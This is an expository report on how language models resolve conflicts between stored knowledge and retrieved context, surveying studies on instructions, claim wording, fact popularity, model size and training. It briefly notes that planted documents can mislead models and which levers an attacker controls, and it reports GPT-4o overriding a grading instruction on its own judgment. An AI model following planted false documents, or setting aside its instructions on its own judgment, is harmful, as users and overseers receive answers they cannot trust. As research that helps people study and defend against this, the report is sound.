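# Detecting conflicts between a language model's stored knowledge and its context while it runs

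## What is a conflict between a model's memory and its context?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on two sources. One is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it can state using only its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other is its context, which is all the text it receives when it runs, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of web searches or other tools. A context-memory conflict exists when the context supports one answer and the model's memory supports another.

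A model's memory stays fixed once training ends, and correcting it is expensive. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, gives this as a reason developers supply facts through the context instead. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model answers. RAG doesn't change the weights, so the old fact remains in the model while the new one is in the context. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting conflicts inevitable.

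When asked for the capital of France, with nothing else in the context, a model outputs Paris. If the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" comes before the question, the model may output either city, often with no sign that its memory and the context conflict. Researchers often test models with false sentences like this. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired countries with wrong capitals ("The capital of Poland is London") to make 62,992 prompts, and Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) includes a version in which France's capital is Beijing, and a paragraph-long one praising Beijing as the heart of France.

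Unlike an experimenter who has put a false sentence in the context, the operator of a deployed system doesn't know in advance whether the context or the model's memory is wrong. The memory may be years out of date, in which case the model should rely on the context. Or the context may be wrong, because the search step fetched an obsolete manual or a page about the wrong person, or because somebody wrote a document to mislead the model. This is why there is interest in detecting the disagreement while the model is running, before anyone acts on its answer.

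### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward block, each of which takes the vectors as input and adds its output to them.

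The running total is called the residual stream, a name from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper on measuring models' uncertainty, describes it as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, which makes it important to anyone looking inside a model.

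Attention heads move information between tokens, while a feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time. In the France example, the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, matters most. An attention head can take information about Tokyo from the context and add it to that vector. Other components can add information that the model learned to associate with France during training. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which the feed-forward block is a kind of lookup table that detects patterns in its input and adds a stored vector for each one it finds.

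After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a table called the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, known as a logit. Leaving aside some rescaling, the arithmetic is:

logits = (starting vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs) × unembedding matrix

A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and scales them into probabilities that sum to one. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for Paris exceeds the logit for Tokyo by 1, Paris is about 2.7 times as probable. With a difference of 3, it is about 20 times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head or block shifted the result towards Paris or Tokyo.

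### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts into three categories. Context-memory conflict is the France case above. In inter-context conflict, two passages in the context contradict each other, regardless of what the model has learned. For example, one retrieved page gives Paris and another gives Tokyo. Such conflicts are common on the open web. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence.

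An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within the model's own memory. The model answers the same question differently depending on the phrasing, typically because its training text contained both answers. To produce such conflicts, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued training four models on material that included contradictory accounts of the same subject, such as two biographies of an invented person that name different universities. They then compared each model with a copy that had seen only consistent accounts. In both versions, next-token predictions grew steadily more certain through most of the layers, and the conflicted version's predictions became uncertain again only in the last few layers.

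This report covers only context-memory conflict, which can be hard to separate from conflict within the model's own memory. A model that has stored two answers to a question has no single memory for a document to contradict, and uncertainty caused by inconsistent training data could be mistaken for uncertainty caused by a document. Augenstein, reporting on a dataset of real web evidence for and against factual claims, finds that knowledge conflicts are rare in retrieved text and that artificial datasets exaggerate their impact.

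### Establishing what a model "knows"

If a model never learned the capital of France, a context that names Tokyo as the capital doesn't contradict anything in its memory. Researchers therefore have to establish what a model has stored before calling something a conflict. They usually use a closed-book test, which *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes as giving the model the question without any sources or tools.

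Skipping this step can be badly misleading. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models, shown a false author for a book, almost never gave the real one. But in the closed-book baseline, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights) recalled none of the authors, so their answers don't show that they favored the context over stored knowledge. For capital cities, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% without any context, so a false capital in the context would usually conflict with what they had stored.

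The closed-book test can also understate or overstate what a model knows, and a lucky guess overstates it. *CLADE* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to pick the disease that a drug treats from five options. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, it was right 25.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The standard correction for chance gives (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200), or about 6%, as the share of these facts the model knew.

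A model that answers a question correctly may also get it wrong when the question is asked differently. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and varied the phrasing, format, surrounding text and language. Some answers changed, including one about the network behind the television series *Zoey 101*, which went from Nickelodeon to MTV. For this reason, many researchers say a model knows a fact only if it answers consistently across paraphrases.

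A wrong closed-book answer is at least as awkward to interpret, because it does not show that the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. On its definitions, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one prompt resembling the text it probably learned from. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers every question in a differently phrased set, including reversed ones (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% of the facts without first writing out intermediate reasoning. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) shows a similar gap appearing after extra training on a specialist subject. The model's closed-book score on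 the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 65 to 44, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model knows by pairing each correct answer with plausible wrong ones (Paris with London, Paris with New York), rather than relying on a single answer. The measure is the fraction of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. The score can come from the output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) to predict some property, in this case whether an answer is correct. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of those numbers. Across three open models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score from the outputs. For 9% of the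 questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

AUROC, the usual measure of how good a detector is, is also based on counting correctly ordered pairs. It is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores two prompts with a conflict at 0.9 and 0.4, and two prompts without one at 0.6 and 0.1. The prompt with a conflict scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on how common conflicts are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will see.

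Different ways of measuring a model's knowledge often give different results. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows an answer, including output probabilities, a classifier on internal activations and asking the model how confident it is. In the worst case, two methods gave the same result on only 7% of questions, for the same model and the same prompts. Shuffling the answer options also changed many of the results.

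In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) take a cautious approach. They count an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it under every variation of the prompt and also rejects the rival answer. They added the second condition because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserts. Even so, they treat the result as a "conservative lower bound" on what the model believes. "The model's memory holds Paris" therefore describes the result of a particular test, and the same prompt might no longer count as a conflict under a stricter or looser test.

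### What a detector might be asked to find

Suppose the question about France comes with the Tokyo sentence, and the model outputs Tokyo. An operator might want to know whether a conflict exists, which source produced the answer, and which source is wrong. These questions are easy to confuse, and a detector can get one right while getting the others wrong.

Whether a conflict exists depends only on what the model's memory and its context support, so there is a conflict here whether the model outputs Paris or Tokyo. The obvious way to check for a conflict is to run the model again without the document and compare the answers, but this takes extra computation and has all the weaknesses of the closed-book test.

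Source attribution means working out which source produced an answer. It is fairly simple in experiments with false contexts. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) replaces the correct name in a passage with a false one. If the model still gives the correct answer, the paper classes the behaviour as parametric. Otherwise it classes the behaviour as non-parametric, meaning that the model copied from the context. But if the document had correctly named Paris, the answer "Paris" could have come from either source. Methods that trace an answer back to training examples or to individual neurons need a lot of computation and full access to the weights, and Augenstein reports that the two approaches give different explanations of the same prediction.

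Which source is wrong depends on facts about the world. There are four possibilities, and all occur in ordinary use. In the table below, the second and fourth examples come from Liu and Roth, and the third builds on one from Fouilhé and colleagues.

| Memory | Context | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model's memory has Canberra as the capital of Australia; a travel blog in the context gives Sydney. |
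| Wrong | Right | Memory has Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services; a news item names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Late in 2026, a user asks who the men's football world champions are. Memory has Argentina, and an old web page gives France, the 2018 winners. Spain won the 2026 final. |
| Right | Right | A user asks what George Washington did for a living. Memory has the first US president; the context describes a jazz trombonist born in 1907. |

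In the last row, neither the model's memory nor the context needs correcting, and the useful response is to ask which George Washington the user meant. Liu and Roth cite a dataset in which more than half of the natural questions were ambiguous in some way, so such cases may be common.

The first two rows show the two causes of context-memory conflict that Xu and colleagues identify, which are misinformation in the context and outdated memory. They complain that some existing remedies train models to trust the context while others train them to distrust it, because their designers did not separate the two causes. A detector that responds only to disagreement would flag both the sentence about Matt Garman and the sentence about Tokyo, but the user needs the model to accept one and reject the other.

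## When does a model follow the context, and when its own memory?

Whether a model follows its context or its memory depends on the passage, the fact, the conversation so far and the instructions. Changing just one of these can take the same model from nearly always following the context to almost never following it. The usual measure is the context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the context's answer.

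### Two early experiments with opposite results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed entity substitution, which replaces the correct name in a passage with a false one. Many later experiments copied the method. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, they changed the passage to say that the US declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Software found and swapped the names, so altered passages were easy to produce, but human graders judged only 84% of them fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

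The main models were versions of T5, a text-generating model that Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) to answer questions from a passage. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then gave it the altered one and counted how often it produced the original answer, the substitute or something else. Their summary measure was the memorization ratio:

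memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer for 20 of 100 altered passages, the substitute for 50 and something else for 30. The memorization ratio is 20/70, or about 29%, because it leaves out the 30 other answers. But the model followed the passage in only half of the 100 cases.

Models fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time. Models fine-tuned on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues concluded that such models were "unlikely to trust the retrieved information over their parametric memory".

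However, much of that memory came from the fine-tuning. For the model trained on Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers didn't appear in that set. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on training-set questions to 2.6%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that entity substitution produces unconvincing passages, because swapping a name leaves behind details that fit the old one. For example, when a passage said "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C.

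The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. For each question, they collected the tested model's closed-book answer and explanation, then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate classifier checked that each explanation and passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after seeing its own explanation. One passage gives Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a government website and a royal palace there.

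Xie and colleagues tested the same eight models on both kinds of passage. With substituted names, the models often kept their closed-book answers, as in the earlier work. With two newly written passages and nothing supporting the closed-book answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from the database Wikidata, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. Because the models were the same, the difference must come from the passages. The ratio varied more on true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the small open model Vicuna-7B.

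In a later test on 31 open models, Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim. The probability of the context's answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19, which supports the earlier finding. They also kept the single sentence and inserted unrelated text about plant cells between it and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this filler raised context-following from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but lowered it by 28 to 39 points in some models from the Qwen3 and Ministral families. Some of the apparent effect of a coherent passage may therefore come from its length, at least in Pythia.

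The models in Xie and colleagues' experiments behaved differently when the context contained evidence for both the remembered answer and a conflicting one. Excluding "uncertain" responses, GPT-4 gave its closed-book answer 65.4% of the time with one passage on each side and 75.4% with two on each side. It still gave that answer 50.3% of the time when two passages contradicted its memory and only one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this preference for the remembered answer confirmation bias.

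The order of the passages had little effect on GPT-4 but a large effect on Llama 2 7B, which gave its closed-book answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. Shortening the contradicting passage to a bare answer reduced how often ChatGPT chose that answer from 56.7% to 18.8%, but shortening the supporting passage made almost no difference.

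A large amount of one-sided evidence makes a model follow the context instead. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a question-answering model trained to read many retrieved passages at once. On Natural Questions, the model's memorization ratio stayed below 3.6%.

### Recent models and a single contradicting sentence

More recent models need far less than a fluent passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five of them on 450 PopQA questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. For each question, a script chose a wrong answer of the right type and put it in a flat statement, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed that film.)

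The study used 9,970 model calls. In the first 2,250, each model answered every question with no context, which gave its closed-book answers. In the next 2,250, the false statement came before the question. Another 2,250 put the model's closed-book answer in the same message, in the form "You said [answer]", followed by the false statement. A further 2,220 used a real conversation, in which the closed-book answer was the model's own earlier turn and the user then presented the false statement. The last 1,000 calls used 100 of the questions to compare an instruction to rely only on the document with one to rely on the model's own knowledge.

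The table gives closed-book accuracy, then the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false statement. The averages for Llama and DeepSeek in the third column come from the study's results for separate groups of questions.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Statement alone | After its own earlier answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
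| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Most of the models usually followed the false statement even when they knew the correct answer. In the "You said" version, GPT-5.5 followed it in 98.2% of the cases where its closed-book answer had been right, and Claude in 93.2%. Llama was the exception, following it in 56.6% of those cases and in 83.0% of the cases where it had been wrong. As the closed-book column shows, the models were wrong about many of these facts to begin with, and wrong answers might be easier to displace, but for most of the models that alone doesn't explain the high rates.

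Putting the model's answer in an earlier turn had a larger effect than reporting it within the user's message. GPT-5.5 followed the false statement 98.2% of the time in the "You said" version but 84.0% of the time in the real conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to commercial models treating "You said" as more text from the user. Only the real conversation announced the conflict, by starting the user's second turn with "New source disagrees," and this could also have contributed.

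DeepSeek's rate fell to 53.4% in the conversation, but that is a share of all its responses, including the 25.5% that gave neither answer, often by hedging. Among the responses that did choose one, about 72% still followed the false statement.

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers had confused three situations, which the study's title refers to. In the first, the model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer. In the second, the model sees a document and something also prompts it to recall its own answer. In the third, the instructions tell the model which source to use. On this account, the quality of the document matters most in the first situation, and the strength of the stored fact matters most in the second. The experiments support the second claim fairly well, but they don't test the first, because every document was the same kind of short, flat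 statement.

### Popular facts and changeable facts

A fact that appears often in the training text should be harder to override than one that appears rarely. Outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in the training text of most commercial models, so researchers use the popularity of its subject as a stand-in. Jeripity Venkata divided the 450 questions into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false statement after giving its own answer.

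| Model | 27–373 views | 379–2,864 views | 2,893–492,490 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |

The study also fitted a logistic regression, which treats popularity as a continuous quantity:

log(odds of following the context) = constant + β × log(page views + 1)

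The odds are the probability of following the context divided by the probability of not following it. For Claude, β was −0.391, so with natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds by about 0.41. If Claude followed a false statement about an obscure film 95% of the time, the formula would predict about 89% for a film with ten times as many views and 76% for one with a hundred times as many. β was between −0.38 and −0.50 for all five models, although Gemini's result was not robust when responses that gave neither answer were treated differently.

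When the false statement appeared with no earlier answer, this gradient almost disappeared. Claude followed the statement 100% of the time for the least popular subjects and 98.7% for the most popular. Only Llama showed a large drop, from 94.7% to 72.0%. Llama rejected some statements because the script had accidentally made them absurd, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of US senator Rand Paul.

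Fouilhé and colleagues found the popularity effect in 17 of their 31 models. The largest, Qwen3-32B, showed essentially none. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. But they estimated popularity from general word frequencies, which may differ from those in Qwen3's training text.

Whether a model follows the context may depend more on how changeable a fact is than on how popular it is. Augenstein reports experiments on questions that included facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Changeability was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would not adopt the context's answer, ahead of popularity. This is awkward for retrieval-augmented generation, because a model most needs to accept a document when the fact is changeable.

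Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none after accounting for popularity. The two results may not conflict, because edit counts for creative works are a poor measure of whether the facts can change. For example, an old film's director stays the same however often volunteers edit its entry.

### Instructions and the type of task

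In Jeripity Venkata's study, telling the model which source to use had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false statement in every case where they chose one of the two answers. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, context-following fell to between 6% and 71%.

The three commercial models (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini) followed the second instruction much better than the two with downloadable weights. Popularity still mattered under it. DeepSeek followed the false statement in 76.5% of cases for the least popular subjects and 39.4% for the most popular, while Claude's rate fell from 11.8% to zero. (These figures appear to count responses that gave neither answer, whereas the overall rates appear to leave them out.)

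These results might suggest that a one-line instruction is enough to protect a good model from false documents. Sun and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They built five kinds of task around the same facts:

- copying out the sentence in a passage that answers a question
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from the model's own knowledge alone
- combining the passage with the model's own knowledge
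- answering from two passages that disagree

In the first four tasks, the passage agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, one question was about what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's belief was that a boulder made them, the plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity did, and the implausible one was that a dance party did. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions for which real sources support different answers, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

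The own-knowledge task instructed the model to ignore everything it had been given and answer from its own belief, so the correct choice was the answer it had previously endorsed, even if that answer was false. GPT-5.2 chose that answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

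In Jeripity Venkata's study, GPT-5.5 resisted the document about 94% of the time under a similar instruction. The two studies used different models, but they also used different tests. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence, usually naming a randomly chosen person, and warned the model about errors. Sun and colleagues used whole passages about questions on which real sources disagree. A model's beliefs about such questions may be weaker, and a capable attacker would probably write something more like these passages than a bare sentence.

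When a plausible contradictory passage also explained why its answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the own-knowledge task fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. On the task of answering from the passage alone, the same explanations raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5%. More forceful instructions helped only a little on the own-knowledge task. When Sun and colleagues replaced a neutral instruction with one that began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", Mistral-7B's accuracy with a plausible contradiction rose from 15% to 23%.

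Memory also interfered when the task required the model to ignore it. On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its memory. Only copying was largely unaffected, and Mistral-7B scored higher on it with implausible passages (85) than with matching ones (77).

A conflict also seems to have little effect when a model writes up supplied data, a task that resembles copying. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to turn into prose. Texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5. The scores came from another language model, Kimi K3, which the researchers chose because it agreed best with human graders. The gap was three to four times as large when a different model did the scoring.

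A model's memory can also override its instructions when it judges answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers with a reference answer that it was supposed to accept as correct. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer under review also said yes, but repeated advice from its source passage to apply motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That judgment is medically sensible but doesn't follow the instructions, and it could distort experiments that use a model to count how often other models follow their context.

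### How the claim and the question are worded

The same false claim can also have very different effects depending on its phrasing. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. They tested 18 open models and analysed the 16 that answered enough of the questions correctly without context. After each claim, they asked two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted a model as following the context only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second, to guard against models that tend to answer no to everything.

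Averaged over the 16 models, six wordings produced significantly more context-following than chance would predict:

- speech addressed to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- formal language
- appeals to an authority
- suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France")
- emotional appeals

Four produced significantly less: counterfactuals, reports of somebody else's belief, weak claims ("might be") and questions.

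Some of these results reflect ordinary reading rather than a weakness. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't say that London is the capital, so a model that answers Paris hasn't contradicted the context. A model that answers London after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be answering within the supposition. The greater effect of child-directed speech and commands is harder to justify, since neither gives evidence that the claim is true.

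*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested how a prompt's wording affects whether models follow false claims about the colours of familiar things. Qwen2.5-7B followed such claims about 90% of the time when the prompt said that the grass was "definitely purple", but 14% of the time when it called the same claim an "unverified rumor". Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted the rate by only about one percentage point. The model's answers thus depended on how the prompt described the claim's status, but hardly at all on how confident the speaker claimed to be.

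Even this sensitivity was fragile. On questions about countries, the gap between high-authority and low-authority wording fell from 45 points to 12 when Shih and colleagues padded the prompt with redundant text that changed neither the facts nor the correct answer.

The wording of the question also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and varied only what followed it, comparing a plain question about a country's capital with unfinished sentences such as "Of course, the capital of France is". This changed the share of answers that Qwen3-14B gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A context-following rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model in another application.

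### Which factors matter most

The table lists the factors in order of their measured effect, using the typical figure where a study covered several models. The order is approximate because the experiments used different models and prompts. The figure for question phrasing is the largest difference found, so its usual effect is probably smaller.

| Factor | Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
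|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Only the document" or "your own knowledge", five models (Jeripity Venkata) | 29 to 94 |
| Phrasing of the question | Plain question or unfinished sentence, Qwen3-14B (Fouilhé and colleagues) | up to 95 |
| Stated standing of the claim | "Definitely" or "unverified rumor", Qwen2.5-7B (Shih and colleagues) | 76 |
| Plausibility | Plausible or implausible contradiction, own-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 (Sun and colleagues) | 38 |
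| Popularity of the fact | Least or most popular third, after an earlier answer, five models (Jeripity Venkata) | 2 to 31 |
| Supporting detail | Single sentence or fluent passage, 31 models (Fouilhé and colleagues) | 1 to 57, median 19 |
| Earlier answer | Statement alone or after the model's own answer, five models (Jeripity Venkata) | 2 to 43, median 14 |

Model size and training also shift the balance, sometimes by as much as the factors in the middle of the table.

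Someone who plants a document can choose its wording, plausibility and supporting detail. The operator controls the instructions, but by default most of the recent models defer to the document. With no instruction and no earlier answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence more than 98% of the time, even though they had answered more than half of the questions correctly without it. Operators therefore can't rely on such a model to reject a false document, since it rarely does so even when it knows the correct answer.

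Models also defer to the context on matters of opinion. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine leading models human-written arguments about disputed questions in US public life. All nine changed their stance on many of the questions. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. Its refusals on contentious subjects dropped sharply once the context contained arguments, even balanced ones.

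An operator could tell the model to use its own knowledge, but the model would then be more likely to reject a correct update, such as the news item about Matt Garman. The instruction is also least reliable when the context contains a plausible, well-explained falsehood.

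## How do model size and training change the balance?

Training can switch which source a model relies on more, its stored knowledge or its context. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that one round of extra training raised a model's context-following rate from 5% to 78%. Model size also has an effect, but studies appear to disagree about its direction.

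### Model size

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, gave three Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) false statements about capital cities and Olympic gold medallists. In separate programming tasks, they told the model that Python no longer had a function or operator that the model had used in its earlier solution. A model counted as following the context if its new solution avoided that function or operator. In the replacement test, it also had to use the new function named in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the context.

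| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, plain false statement | 47.7 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Capitals, statement attributed to the country's president | 16.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Olympic winners, plain false statement | 100.0 | 95.2 | 76.7 |
| Code, function removed | 5.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Code, function replaced by a new one | 1.9 | 9.4 | 25.7 |
| Code, operator removed | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

On the factual questions, the larger models relied more on memory, probably because they had stored the facts more firmly. In Bae and colleagues' figures for code, the larger models relied less on memory, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that larger models generally rely on it more. A likely reason is that writing a program without a familiar function takes skill. When the 8B model avoided a removed function, about four in five of its programs worked, compared with one in four for the 1B model.

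Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *ConflictBank* that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting information, even on factual questions. They gave multiple-choice questions to twelve models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They base their claim about size on a test in which the context contained two passages in random order, one supporting the model's closed-book answer and one contradicting it. In the Llama 2 family, the memorization ratio fell by about 5 points from 7B to 13B and by about 6 more from 13B to 70B.

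Both answers were in the context, so this ratio measures which passage the model chose. A model that ignored its memory and chose passages at random would score 50%, and all twelve models scored higher. The falling ratio therefore means the larger models had less confirmation bias, which isn't necessarily a weakness. They were also more affected by the order of the passages. When the contradicting passage came last, the ratio was 56.4% for Llama 2 7B and 39.0% for Llama 2 70B.

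Some of the contradicting passages answered a different question, because they described a future date (Elon Musk as head of Google in 2035) or a different person with the same name. When Su and colleagues added the date or description to the question, the ratio for Llama 3 70B fell from 67.5% to 8.3%.

The two studies' results on factual questions are therefore compatible. Larger models seem more likely to keep to a well-known fact when a single false sentence contradicts it, but less likely to choose the passage that matches their memory when given two passages. Kim and colleagues' results with Pythia, a family of open models, support the first finding. At the end of pretraining, the larger Pythia models relied more on memory when it conflicted with the context, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model gave its remembered answer 86.8% of the time.

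The effects of training persist in larger models. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were about the right subject. At every size, training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the correct answer, but reduced it when they supported a wrong answer or when there were no test documents.

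### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, but nobody explicitly teaches it when to trust a document. To find out how models learn this, Kim and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They varied three properties of the text.

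The first was repetition. When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall the facts but not to use a biography in its context, because nothing earlier in a training document gave the answer. In another version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model could predict the second mention of a fact by copying the first, and it learned both to copy and to recall. However, when the context conflicted with its stored knowledge, it followed the context even when it gave the remembered fact a very high probability.

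Kim and colleagues next introduced inconsistency by giving each fact in a person's first paragraph a 1% chance of being wrong. Copying now failed about 1% of the time, so memory became more reliable once the model's recall was more than about 99% accurate. When context and memory conflicted, the model followed the context early in training and its memory later. As it relied less on copying, it also became worse at using the context to answer questions about people it had never seen, and its accuracy on them ended at 31.5%.

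Making some people much more common than others largely solved this problem. The tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. Many people were too rare to memorize, so copying stayed useful, and accuracy on unseen people ended at 84.0%. In conflicts, the model came to rely on memory for the most common 5% of people and on the context for the rarest 5%, much like the popularity effect in commercial models. When frequencies were skewed but there was no inconsistency, the model followed the context however confident its memory was.

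These were eight-layer models trained on formulaic text, but Pythia's pretraining checkpoints show a similar sequence. Early checkpoints followed the context, and later ones relied more on memory.

Inconsistency can have the opposite effect when the contradictions are in separate passages. Su and colleagues continued pretraining several models on a mixture of accurate and conflicting passages. With one conflicting passage for every two accurate ones, Mistral 7B gave its original closed-book answer less often, a drop of 37.6%. After training on such a mixture, Qwen1.5 4B became more likely to choose a contradicting passage placed last (82.1%, up from 77.5%). The contradictions made the models' memory unreliable, whereas the errors in Kim and colleagues' experiment made copying unreliable.

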